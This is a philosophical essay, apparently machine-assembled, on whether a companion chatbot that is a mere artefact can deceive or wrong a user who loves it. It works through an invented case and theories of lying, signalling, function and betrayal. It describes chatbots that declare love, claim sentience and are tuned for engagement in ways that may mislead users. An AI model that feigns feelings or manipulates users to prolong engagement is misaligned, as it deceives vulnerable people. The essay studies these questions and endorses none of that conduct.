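# Whether an AI that is only an artefact can wrong or deceive a person who came to care for it

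## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI are conversational AI products that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users come to love the character they talk to, and some of them later complain that it lied to them or betrayed them. Sceptics often reply that a chatbot is a mere artefact, meaning a made thing that has functions but no experiences, understanding or aims of its own. They conclude that it cannot lie to anyone or owe anyone anything, so the user has nobody to be angry with. People dispute whether "mere artefact" correctly describes the AI systems of 2026, let alone later ones. The question here is how much follows if it does.

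In an invented case, Ana talks every evening for a year with an AI companion called Sam. She knows Sam is a program but has never looked into how it works. Sam sends her affectionate messages, telling her that it loves her and that it missed her that day, and she comes to love it. Then the company releases an update, and Sam's replies become short and cold. Ana tells a friend that Sam lied to her and never cared.

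Both the attachment and the update in the story have real counterparts. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a Replika user who had wanted someone to listen and fell in love while knowing that "it's just codes". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some users reported "genuine grief" after companies removed a companion's affectionate behaviour or began to charge for it.

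### How a chatbot comes to write "I love you"

The core of a companion chatbot is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the conversation so far, it produces a likely continuation, a fragment of a word at a time. To give the model a character, the company adds a persona instruction, a text placed before the user's messages that the user normally never sees. A 404 Media news report, *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, described how the website of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had exposed such instructions, including those for a romantic character called Ani. An unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, tells the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". A model alone keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so memory has to be added. *MemoryBank* (2023) describes software that stores past conversations,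 summaries of events and a portrait of the user, and retrieves whatever is relevant when the user writes again. The company can also tune the system on how users respond. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a second model on signals from users' conversations to score candidate replies, and had the chatbot discard those with low scores. They tested this on groups of 10,000 new users of the Chai platform, using a language model that is tiny by present standards. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

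So when Sam writes "I missed you, how was your sister's wedding?", a model has continued a text that contains an instruction to play a lover and a stored note about a sister. A filter may also have selected that reply because similar ones kept other people talking. We can describe all these steps without mentioning a feeling, but that doesn't prove Sam has none, just as a complete account of Ana's neurons wouldn't prove that she has none. The claim that Sam feels nothing therefore has to come from the mere-artefact assumption.

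The account does show that the declaration of love depends on design. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots on adolescents' mental-health conversations, includes a conversation in which a teen asks a chatbot to type "I love you" without the disclaimers. The chatbot offers the phrase only as words the teen wants to hear, not as a feeling of its own. Somebody could have built Sam to respond the same way.

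### Four arguments in one reply

Ana's friend might answer that Sam is software and that she should stop being silly. That answer runs together four arguments, and they need separate names:

- (a) The intention argument. To deceive people is to cause a false belief in them on purpose. Sam has no purposes, so Sam did not deceive Ana.
- (b) The duty argument. To wrong people is to violate a duty that one owes to them in particular. Artefacts owe nobody anything, so Sam did not wrong Ana.
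- (c) The blame argument. Only a being that understands what it is doing, and has control over it, can deserve blame. Sam has neither the understanding nor the control.
- (d) The projection argument. Ana herself put the care into Sam, as a child gives feelings to a doll. So nobody misled her.

The intention, duty and blame arguments reach conclusions about Sam, and only the projection argument's conclusion covers everybody, including the people who wrote Sam's persona instruction. Even if Sam did nothing wrong, the claim that nobody did anything wrong needs a separate argument, a need that is easy to overlook.

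The sceptic also accepts half of Ana's claim. If Sam is a mere artefact, it never cared, and the messages professing love that it sent for a year were false if taken literally. They still disagree about whether that falsehood amounts to a lie or a wrong, and who would have committed it.

### Harms, wrongs and who can commit them

Ana is clearly unhappy, but whether she has been harmed is a separate question, and whether anyone has wronged her is another. The usual source for the distinction between harms and wrongs is the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, and *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) applies it to AI. Feinberg defines a harm as a setback to an interest, and people have an interest in anything whose condition leaves them better or worse off. He defines a wrong as unjust treatment, meaning conduct that the person responsible cannot morally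 defend. An attacker who is badly injured when the victim fights back has been harmed but not wronged. An earthquake can harm thousands of people without wronging them, but a builder who cut corners on their houses did wrong them.

Feinberg also doesn't count mere hurts as harms. These are unpleasant experiences that don't interfere with any interest. A miserable week after the update might be no more than a hurt. If Ana stops sleeping and loses her job, or finds that she let her friendships lapse during the year with Sam, she has suffered a harm. One could establish these facts about her life without settling anything about Sam's nature or the company's conduct.

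Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. If the year with Sam left Ana less lonely and on balance better off, she might still object that someone fed her falsehoods the whole time, which would be a wrong without an overall harm. If instead the company went bankrupt and the servers stopped, Ana could be devastated even though perhaps nobody had treated her unjustly. Diberardino and colleagues point out a known weakness in Feinberg's measure of harm. It compares how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared, so a harm that happens to prevent a greater one does not register. If Sam kept Ana out of an abusive relationship, the comparison may show no harm, however badly things ended.

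The earthquake is also an example of causing harm without being responsible for it. To be morally responsible is to be answerable, so that other people can reasonably demand an explanation, an apology or some repair. Blameworthiness also takes more than causing harm. If a careful driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a cyclist, the driver has caused the injury but doesn't deserve blame for it. Sam's messages certainly helped cause Ana's grief, and a sceptic can admit this because none of the four arguments is about causes.

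A wrong is done by a moral agent to a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can have moral duties and answer for keeping or breaking them, and a moral patient is a being to whom others have duties. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient, because its parents owe it care and it owes them nothing. On the sceptic's assumption, Sam appears to be neither, since it lacks the understanding needed to keep a duty and has no experiences or aims for anyone to respect. Ana's complaint requires that Sam or someone behind Sam be a moral agent, and that Ana be a moral patient, which nobody doubts. It does not require Sam to be a patient, so whether people owe anything to chatbots is a separate dispute.

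### Why the arguments do not stand or fall together

The intention argument would fail if something can deceive without intending to. Biologists use the word in this sense when they say that some orchids deceive male wasps by resembling females. Sam may well have deceived Ana in the same sense, but it would not follow that Sam owed her the truth, since an orchid owes a wasp nothing.

If the duty argument fails and artefacts can owe something to people, the intention argument could still be sound. People often wrong each other without deception, for instance by forgetting a promise they made sincerely. Sam's sudden coldness might then wrong Ana even if no message had deceived her.

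The blame argument can also still hold if the duty argument fails, because blame and wronging can each occur without the other. A man who opens his neighbour's letter, mistaking it for his own, has intruded on her but has a good excuse. Someone could hold that Sam likewise wronged Ana but deserves no blame. Conversely, a person who carelessly burns down an uninhabited forest may deserve blame although no particular person has a complaint.

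The projection argument can fail even if everything the sceptic says about Sam is true. A forged love letter has no intentions, owes nothing and cannot deserve blame, but the forger has still deceived the person who reads it. If Sam's makers are like the forger, Ana is right to complain, and her only mistake is to blame Sam instead of them. A person can also be mistaken about a moral agent without being deceived. A customer may convince himself that a polite barista is in love with him, and the mistake is his own even though the barista is a moral agent who has intentions and duties and can deserve blame.

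The arguments are independent in the sense that none entails another. But the intention, duty and blame arguments all assume that Sam is a mere artefact, so anyone who gave up that premise would have to reconsider all three. The projection argument might hold even without it, as the barista's case suggests.

### ELIZA and the users who knew

The projection argument is about as old as the chatbot. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed a program called ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. It was called the first chatbot only later, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never intended it as one. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program looks for a keyword in what the user has typed, splits the sentence around it using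 a fixed template and reassembles the pieces. For example, it answers "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients mainly by reflecting their own remarks back to them.

DOCTOR had a rule for expressing sympathy. If the user typed "I am" followed later in the sentence by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", one of the stock replies was "I am sorry to hear you are", followed by that word. Weizenbaum printed the whole script as an appendix, so any reader could find the rule that produced this reply.

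In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalls that his secretary, who had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He offered this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By 1976, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he had become alarmed. He had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved, and he now thought that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (passage reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

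This is the first recorded case of people growing attached to a program that they knew to be a program, but the evidence is thin. The story of the secretary rests on one remark, reported by Weizenbaum himself. Her wish for privacy doesn't establish love or delusion, since people also like to be alone with a diary. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like attribution may have been cooperation. The Eliza Archaeology project warns that later writers often confuse the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" of the published dialogue, the text of which changed between early versions. The anecdote supports only the modest claim that a person may confide in something they know to be a program.

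Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some other users of ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. A plain notice would have corrected their error, but it would do nothing for the secretary or Ana, who did not make that error. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, likewise says that most users of present-day products already know that no human is there and feel a sense of connection anyway. Indurkhya (2023), in *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots*, uses the term "self deception" for people who knowingly treat a chatbot as a sentient being, with ELIZA's users as the model case. The term already favours the projection argument, since it implies that the user is both deceiver and deceived.

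Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains material for both sides of that argument. He wrote that the insight and background knowledge users credited to ELIZA were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", but he also acknowledged that one of the program's principal objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding. Users may supply a belief that a designer has worked to sustain. Researchers now call the users' contribution anthropomorphisation. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the cues that encourage it, such as a name, a voice or the words "I feel".

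Chat logs show how closely the two can be connected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 users. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. All 19 users had misjudged whether the chatbot was sentient, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users. Ana can point out that the chatbot responded to the user, though a sceptic can reply that in these exchanges the user spoke of love first.

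We can't tell from a log which of them is right, because they disagree about what counts as misleading someone. That question needs philosophical argument, as does the question of whether an artefact can owe a duty. Experiments can establish whether people call a machine's false statement a lie, or blame the machine for it, but people may be consistent in such judgements and still mistaken. We need field studies to learn what companions actually write and what happens to users afterwards, and these studies bear mostly on harm. Courts and regulators decide who must pay or change a product under a particular law, and they can find against a company without deciding whether Sam deceived anyone. Few researchers have combined these kinds of work. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots and found little empirical research that led from observed effects on users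 to concrete guidance for designers or regulators.

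## Whether a program without intentions can deceive

When Ana says that Sam lied to her, she uses a stricter word than "deceived". *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be untrue, addresses it to someone she takes to be a person, and intends that person to believe it. Each condition requires a belief or an intention. Even making a statement does, because a speaker has to mean her words in one of their usual senses. If Sam is a mere artefact, it meets none of these conditions and has never told a lie. Somebody may still have lied through it. Mahon notes that people can lie to each other through a machine, as when a customer types false answers into a bank's cash machine.

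### What the traditional definition of deception requires

Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement. Someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief without saying anything. But deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. On the traditional definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. Philosophers have since proposed corrections to this definition, which we can use to test Sam's messages one condition at a time.

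For Sam to have deceived Ana, she must have ended up with a false belief, and we can grant for now that she believed Sam cared for her. The messages must have caused that belief by giving her evidence for it. A drug that made her feel loved would not have deceived her, but loving words are ordinary evidence of love. The deceiver must also know or believe that the belief is false, and Sam seems not to meet this condition, since it knows nothing. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the condition because of cases like that of Michael, who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived her, so perhaps a deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. Sam trivially meets this weaker condition, because it has no beliefs.

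So Sam meets every condition for deception except the one set by the word "intentionally". Philosophers include that word because, if deceiving were simply causing a false belief, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive whoever saw it, and so would an honest person who passed on a mistake. Carson and many others therefore use "deceive" only when the misleading is intentional, and "mislead" whether or not it is. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, however, hold that people can deceive unintentionally. Their definition covers causing "another person" to acquire a false belief, which suggests that they had only persons in mind as deceivers. Without that restriction, their definition would imply that Sam deceived Ana, but also that the white object deceives people who see it as red.

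The disagreement is partly about which verb to use. It is more useful to ask whether there is a category between deliberate acts and accidents, and whether Sam's messages belong in it.

### Intention as a pattern of behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to define intention so that a program could have intentions without having a mind. Ward and colleagues (2023) did this with causal games, which are diagrams of decisions and other variables, with arrows showing what influences what. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises the approach, which defines belief, intention and deception only in terms of behaviour. A system counts as an agent if it would adapt its policy (its rule for acting) if its actions influenced the world differently. It intends an outcome, roughly, if some other policy would do just as well once that outcome was guaranteed.

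The paper's example is a game between a defender, who may be strong or weak, and a possible attacker. Because the defender is rarely weak, its best policy is to stand its ground every time, and the attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats. If the attacker were going to hold back whatever happened, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating whenever it is weak. So the defender bluffs to prevent an attack, and by this definition it intends to prevent one.

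To apply the same test to Sam, we have to treat the company's tuning process as part of the system, since the tuning is what adapts. Suppose Ana would keep chatting whatever Sam wrote. Tuning for longer conversations would then no longer favour declarations of love, so in this thin sense Sam intends to keep her chatting. It is harder to say whether Sam intends her to believe that it loves her. Suppose she would believe this whatever Sam wrote. If she stays because of that belief, the tuning would no longer favour loving messages, and the belief counts as intended. If she stays because she enjoys reading such messages, whether or not she believes them, the tuning would still favour them, and her false belief is a by-product.

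A mere artefact could pass or fail this test, because the test doesn't depend on experience or understanding. The sceptic who says that Sam has no intentions must therefore mean intentions of a richer kind, and must explain why deception requires them. The sceptic can fairly reply that such a minimal definition is useful for testing systems, but that calling the result an intention doesn't make Sam any more answerable for it.

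### Starting from the person deceived

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver's intentions. They argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate what it does, or create an illusion that it is sentient, without anyone intending this. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, whether or not anyone profits from it, for instance when people misplace their trust or hand the care of a vulnerable person to a machine.

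This account helps Ana, who would not have to prove anything about Sam's internal states or the company's plans, but it counts too many cases as deception. A polite barista would be a deceiver merely because a customer misread the politeness. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that a definition must at least distinguish deception from error, which an account that looks only at the victim struggles to do. Sharkey and Sharkey could answer that they want to prevent harm, whatever we call it, through legislation and a framework for assessing sensitive uses of robots. That is a good reason for regulation, but it reduces Ana's complaint to having been mistaken and having suffered for it.

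Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, also studies deception through its effects on the target, but argues that humans do the deceiving. A robot is only their tool, like a costume that a designer wears at a masquerade. Sætra calls it full deception when a person takes the machine for a human being or an animal. In partial deception, the person knows what the machine is but can't help subconsciously reacting as if it were alive. Ana has always known that Sam is a program, so at most she was partially deceived. It is less clear whether she had a false belief. If asked whether Sam loved her, she might have said "probably not" and then thought about it for the rest of the evening. Degrees of confidence describe that state of mind better than belief or disbelief.

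### Two bits towards a falsehood

Students of animal signals already work with degrees of probability, and they don't need intentions either. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a general definition around such cases, which Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote and then criticise. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders send it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. The amount of information that a message m carries about a state q is

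I(m, q) = log₂( P(q given m) / P(q) ).

The message carries no information about q if it leaves the probability where it was, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose Ana at first thinks there is a 0.1 probability that someone in the conversation will care for her, perhaps because she has read that AI systems might one day have feelings. Sam's messages then raise this to 0.4. If Sam is only an artefact, nobody in the conversation cares for her.

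| | Before Sam's messages | After | Information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone here cares for Ana (false) | 0.1 | 0.4 | log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 |
| Nobody here cares for Ana (true) | 0.9 | 0.6 | log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.58 |

The messages have moved Ana 2 bits towards the falsehood that someone cares, although she still thinks it more likely that nobody does. She might not count as deceived on the traditional definition, which requires a false belief, but she has been misled on Skyrms's definition.

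She went wrong in how she weighed the messages. Her odds that someone cared rose sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so by Bayes's rule she must have treated the messages as six times as likely if someone cared as if no one did. That might be about right for letters from a human admirer. But if a persona instruction would have produced the same messages in either case, the correct factor was 1, and her probability should have stayed at 0.1.

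Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's test for misleading signals goes wrong when there are three or more possibilities. Suppose there is a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2, including the empty one. Skyrms would have to say that you have been misled, even though you have learned something. They propose to call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Ana's case still counts as misleading under this test, because it involves only two possibilities. With two, lowering the probability of the true one reduces accuracy on every measure that they consider.

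Their treatment of the fireflies is more of a problem for her. Once mimicry is common and male *Photinus* have adjusted to it, a flash indicates only that one kind of female or the other is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accept the odd consequence that the flash then no longer misleads the male, although it did when the mimicry was new. To avoid this consequence, they later proposed a new account of what signals mean, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, on which mimicry does deceive. On either account, what the receiver has learned to expect matters. Ana learned the value of "I love you" from people, so she is like a male who meets the first mimics. A child who grows up with machines that write it to everybody might not adjust her probabilities at all when one writes it to her.

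### Who gains, and what the messages are for

Nothing goes well or badly for a mere artefact, so Sam can't gain by misleading Ana, but the company can. Suppose Ana paid $10 a month for twelve months, or $120 in all, but would have left after three months and paid only $30 if she had known for certain that nobody cared. Skyrms compares what each party gets with what it would have got had the receiver known the truth, so the company's benefit is $90. His definition of deception also requires that Ana lost by it, which is true if the extra nine months made her lose some friendships. If they made her less lonely and did no damage, she wasn't deceived in his sense.

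Artiga and Paternotte think deception requires neither a benefit to the sender nor a loss to the receiver. White lies can help the person who hears them, and some people tell lies that leave themselves worse off in order to help others, but both are still lies. Fallis and Lewis drop the receiver's loss but keep the sender's benefit, because if misleading people benefits the sender, that benefit reinforces the misleading signal, and people are not misled by accident. They also show that Skyrms's comparison doesn't guarantee this reinforcement. Suppose Ana would have paid $140 for a Sam that was warm and attentive but never mentioned feelings of its own. Declaring love then earns more than the $30 from full candour, but less than saying nothing about feelings. A company that tuned for revenue would tend to phase the declarations out, and until then they might be only a mistake.

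Artiga and Paternotte define something as deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping a piece of information from them, and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. That explanation can involve a designer's intention, as with a screwdriver, or natural selection. On this definition, deception need not be deliberate, but misinforming someone by accident doesn't count. A capuchin monkey that mistakenly sees a predator and raises the alarm misinforms the others, but the call exists because it has been accurate often enough, so the monkey has made an error and hasn't deceived them.

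Whether Sam's "I missed you" has a deceptive function depends on where it came from. The language model can write the sentence because people have written it to each other, mostly sincerely, and nothing in that history favoured misleading Ana. The persona instruction to play a lover does reflect a designer's intention, but the designer may have meant only to entertain, as with the same instruction in a film script. If the designer wanted users to think that somebody cared, that is deception in the traditional sense, and we don't need a theory of functions to identify it.

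Tuning resembles natural selection. Fallis and Lewis describe the evolution of signals with urns of coloured balls, where each urn is a situation and each colour is a signal. After every round, balls of the chosen colour go in or come out depending on how successful the signal was. The filter that Irvine and colleagues tested on Chai users worked similarly. Such a process can favour a sentence that misleads people even if no one has noticed that it does.

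Even when a program is rewarded for longer chats, whether "I missed you" is deceptive depends on why it keeps Ana talking. She may keep talking because the sentence makes her think that someone missed her. Its function is then deceptive, like that of the firefly's flash, because it works by misleading her. Or she may keep talking because the sentence is nice to read, as a novel is, and her false belief is then a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. Irvine and colleagues measured how long conversations lasted and whether users came back, and either explanation could account for their results. Researchers could test which is right by giving two groups the same affectionate replies, making it thoroughly clear to one group that the program feels nothing, and checking whether its members leave sooner. If they stay just as long, the false belief was not what kept people talking.

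The functional theory remains in dispute. Krstić (2023), in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, prefers it to Skyrms's approach because it also covers deceivers that send no signal. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional theories, Skyrms's in particular, count some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. If he is right, calling a signal functionally deceptive does not establish that it exploits anyone. *Deception as mimicry* defends and refines Artiga and Paternotte's version against other critics, including Fallis and Lewis.

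### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher offers a definition of deception made for machines. He finds the usual definitions awkward for robots because a robot may deceive us about whether it has beliefs and intentions. He starts from the work of Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who hold that every conversation has standing norms. These often call for truthfulness but sometimes for tact, as when a friend asks about his poem and you say that he must have put a lot of work into it. In their view, an utterance is deceptive when it breaks these norms to serve an ulterior end, and robots should sometimes deceive for a greater good.

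Danaher extends the idea from speech to appearance and behaviour. On his account, robotic deception occurs when (a) a robot uses a signal, such as a sentence or a human-like cue, (b) this use violates the expectations that usually go with the signal, most commonly because the signal is false or misleading, and (c) this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of a third party. He is writing about robots with bodies, but none of the three conditions requires a body.

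Sam's messages are signals, and the company's income is an ulterior end, so the difficult condition for Ana is (b). If she set Sam up as a character in a romantic game, the norms may be those of play, and a declaration of love would not violate them. If the company advertised a companion that would really care, they are closer to the norms between people. (How far joining in a pretence makes the mistake her own, as it might for the audience of a magic show, is a matter for the projection argument.)

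Danaher then divides robotic deception by what the signal is about. In external state deception, the signal is about the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads patients about their health to tempt them into treatment they don't need. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Sam's "I love you" is an example if Sam is a mere artefact. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it has. Danaher borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from the user while a concealed camera keeps recording.

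Sætra doubts that Danaher's last two kinds of deception can be separated, because faking a state also conceals its absence. A robot that strokes its chin before answering suggests that it is puzzled and hides that it could have answered at once. "I missed you today" likewise gives a false impression of longing and hides that nothing was waiting for Ana between messages. Danaher's distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A company could stop superficial state deception by removing the declarations of love, but that would do nothing about a concealed camera.

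For every kind of deception, Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano loves Roxane but writes to her in the name of the handsome Christian, so that she falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. Ana's case is bleaker, because Roxane could at least discover that the author of the letters loved her. Behind Sam's messages Ana would find a company with an interest in her subscription, where very likely nobody knew her name.

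### Whether feigned love is a deception at all

Danaher argues that what he calls superficial state deception is, in most cases, not deception. He bases this on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that if a robot consistently behaves as though it loves you, you are warranted in believing that it does, and you ought, other things being equal, to respond accordingly. His main reason is that we also have to judge each other's love by behaviour. Danaher knows from his own experience that he loves his partner, but she can only go by how he behaves.

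Danaher also argues that no other evidence should override behaviour. If a robot behaves as consistently as a dog, he thinks that treating only the dog's whimper as real, because the dog is made of living tissue, shows an unjustified loyalty to biology. He does not think that having a brain is decisive either. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like anyone else, and nobody treats their feelings as fake. Even if such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all, he thinks we would have no good reason to ignore their behaviour as evidence of what they feel.

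The theory doesn't require us to take every cue at face value. Eyes painted on a robot are no evidence that it can see. A better test is whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe what they are wearing. The behaviour has to cover what we would normally expect of the capacity, and it has to be consistent. A robot that shows affection but at other times acts against its user's interests may be a false friend.

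Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, takes the opposite view: "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". She allows that simulated thinking might be thinking, but objects that robots which cry or express concern trick people into believing that something in the relationship is mutual. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) take a similar view in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They place designs on a scale from 0, for machines that claim nothing human, to 3, for machines that claim a self with emotions and desires, which would include Sam. They call present-day claims of that sort "an explicit lie", acceptable only in extreme cases, such as telling a person close to suicide "I will miss you if you die". But "lie" is stronger than their own definitions support, because they define deception as deliberate while including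 designs that mislead by accident. They also say that they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient.

Turkle is right about Sam under the mere-artefact assumption, because we have stipulated that Sam feels nothing. Danaher challenges the stipulation by asking how she would know. That is a good question about AI systems in general, but it gives less support to his conclusion that superficial state deception isn't deception. He is explicit that ethical behaviourism concerns what we are entitled to believe and takes no position on what feelings are. If Sam's behaviour is complete and consistent but Sam feels nothing, then Danaher's argument shows that Ana isn't foolish to believe Sam's declarations, but they are still false. A shopkeeper who accepts a perfect forgery of a banknote also has excellent grounds for a false belief, and the forger has still deceived him.

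Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel offer another defence of robots' emotional displays, which Danaher also describes. They reject the assumption that an emotional signal is honest only if it reflects a matching inner state. Emotions, they argue, are ways for two or more agents to coordinate their actions, and a cue is true to the extent that it helps them do so. People also respond to such cues immediately, without working out what is in the other's mind, so the response "does not require any false beliefs". This is plausible for a smile or a soothing tone of voice, but less so for a year of sentences about having missed someone, because Ana could consider and believe their content. When she says that Sam never cared, she is objecting that those sentences were untrue, and the fact that they helped the two of them get along does not answer her objection.

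Language models create a further difficulty for ethical behaviourism. A model trained on human writing has learned from many declarations of love, and would produce loving words whether or not it felt anything. The factor in Ana's calculation is then 1 instead of 6, and the words are no evidence of feeling. Danaher's theory suggests that Ana should look for more, because a few sentences are not a complete repertoire of behaviour. But human writing also describes many people who love consistently, remember birthdays and stay patient when they are tired, and a good imitation would include all of that. If imitation would explain the additional behaviour equally well, that behaviour adds little evidence.

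He would do better to consider a wider range of behaviour. With a different persona instruction, the model that plays Sam could play someone who despises Ana, and it may be playing a devoted partner to thousands of other people on the same evening. If we apply Danaher's own standard to everything the model does, it has no consistent affection for Ana. The character Sam is harder to judge, because it was always loving until the update. Its later coldness is weak evidence about the earlier period, just as a man's coldness after a brain injury doesn't show that he was pretending before.

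### Concealment as betrayal

Danaher is much stricter about hidden states. He draws on Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase governed by a contract, and thick relations, such as friendship and family. Margalit calls shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging the glue of a thick relation, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. Someone who betrays the other person dissolves this glue by giving them good reason to re-evaluate what the relation meant, typically by dealing with a third party behind their back.

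Danaher argues that some robots enter into thick relations with their users. Companies design and market them as friends and companions, and they can build up a shared history with a person. If such a robot conceals something that works against its user, it betrays her, and the greater good does not excuse this as easily as it might excuse a breach of a thin relation. In Ana's case, the tuning might be what is concealed. If she tells Sam she has to be up at six, and a filter selects the tender reply most likely to keep her there until two, the affection would hide a function that serves the company at her expense.

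Danaher acknowledges that the argument has an ironic consequence. Hidden state deception can break up a thick relation only if one existed, and he holds that robots can have thick relations because their outward affection isn't fake. Anyone who agrees with Turkle that the whole relationship was an illusion cannot explain why betraying it is especially bad. This is a serious problem if Sam is only an artefact, because Sam's side of the relation was then empty from the start.

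It is also somewhat unclear who the betrayer would be. Danaher writes that designers and manufacturers should not escape the duties of loyalty merely because their product is a robot, but he also describes them as outsiders to the relation between robot and user. If Sam is a mere artefact, it cannot be disloyal, and an outsider has no loyalty to break. Danaher mentions an alternative that would solve this problem. The law already imposes duties of loyalty in some professional relationships, such as between lawyer and client, and similar duties could bind the people who make or control a robot. Ana could then complain of disloyalty without first showing that she and Sam were friends. Ordinary betrayal presupposes trust, which is more than relying on a thing to work, and whether anyone can trust an artefact in that sense is a separate question.

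### What survives if Sam is a mere artefact

If Sam has no aims of its own, it did not deceive Ana in the traditional sense, and under the behavioural definition of intention it could have deceived her only in a weaker sense. It may still have deceived her functionally, but to show this, Ana would need evidence that Sam's declarations persisted because they gave users a false idea of what they were talking to. She cannot get that evidence from her own chat history, though the company might be able to get it from its tests.

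Deception of this kind is not morally wrong in itself, and nobody blames a *Photuris* firefly for it. Harm to people is a reason to step in, as Sharkey and Sharkey emphasise, but there would be just as much reason if the wind had turned a road sign the wrong way, and no one would have deceived the drivers. Sam differs from the firefly because people maintain it and can find out what effect its messages have. Suppose the company's own tests show that users stay because they believe the declarations of love, and the company keeps those declarations in. Carson's definition covers intentionally causing someone to persist in a false belief, and another that Mahon reviews covers intentionally allowing it. From then on, the company would be deceiving Ana in a quite traditional sense, using Sam to do it.

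## Whether an artefact can owe anything to anyone

If the company knowingly keeps Sam's declarations of love in place, people have used Sam to deceive Ana. But Ana's complaint is about Sam itself, which told her that it loved her and then turned cold, and she thinks it owed her better. According to the duty argument, she is mistaken, because Sam is not the sort of thing that can owe her better treatment. The fact that people made Sam isn't enough to show this, because people also make companies, and a company can owe Ana a refund.

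### Duties to someone in particular

Suppose Ana's friend Ben has promised to drive her to the airport. If he stays in bed, he acts wrongly, and he also wrongs Ana, who can complain in a way that his disapproving neighbours can't. Ben has a directed duty, meaning one he owes to somebody. Other duties may be owed to nobody. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, suggests that an obligation not to destroy beautiful things wantonly may be an example.

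The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld paired directed duties with claims. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, uses a definition that comes to this in Ben's case:

Ana has a claim that Ben drive her if and only if Ben has a duty to Ana to drive her.

The philosopher Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), points out that Ana's claim against Sam and Sam's duty to Ana are the same relation described from opposite ends, like "greater than" and "less than". So Ana can't first establish a claim, perhaps from the depth of her attachment, and then infer that Sam has a duty.

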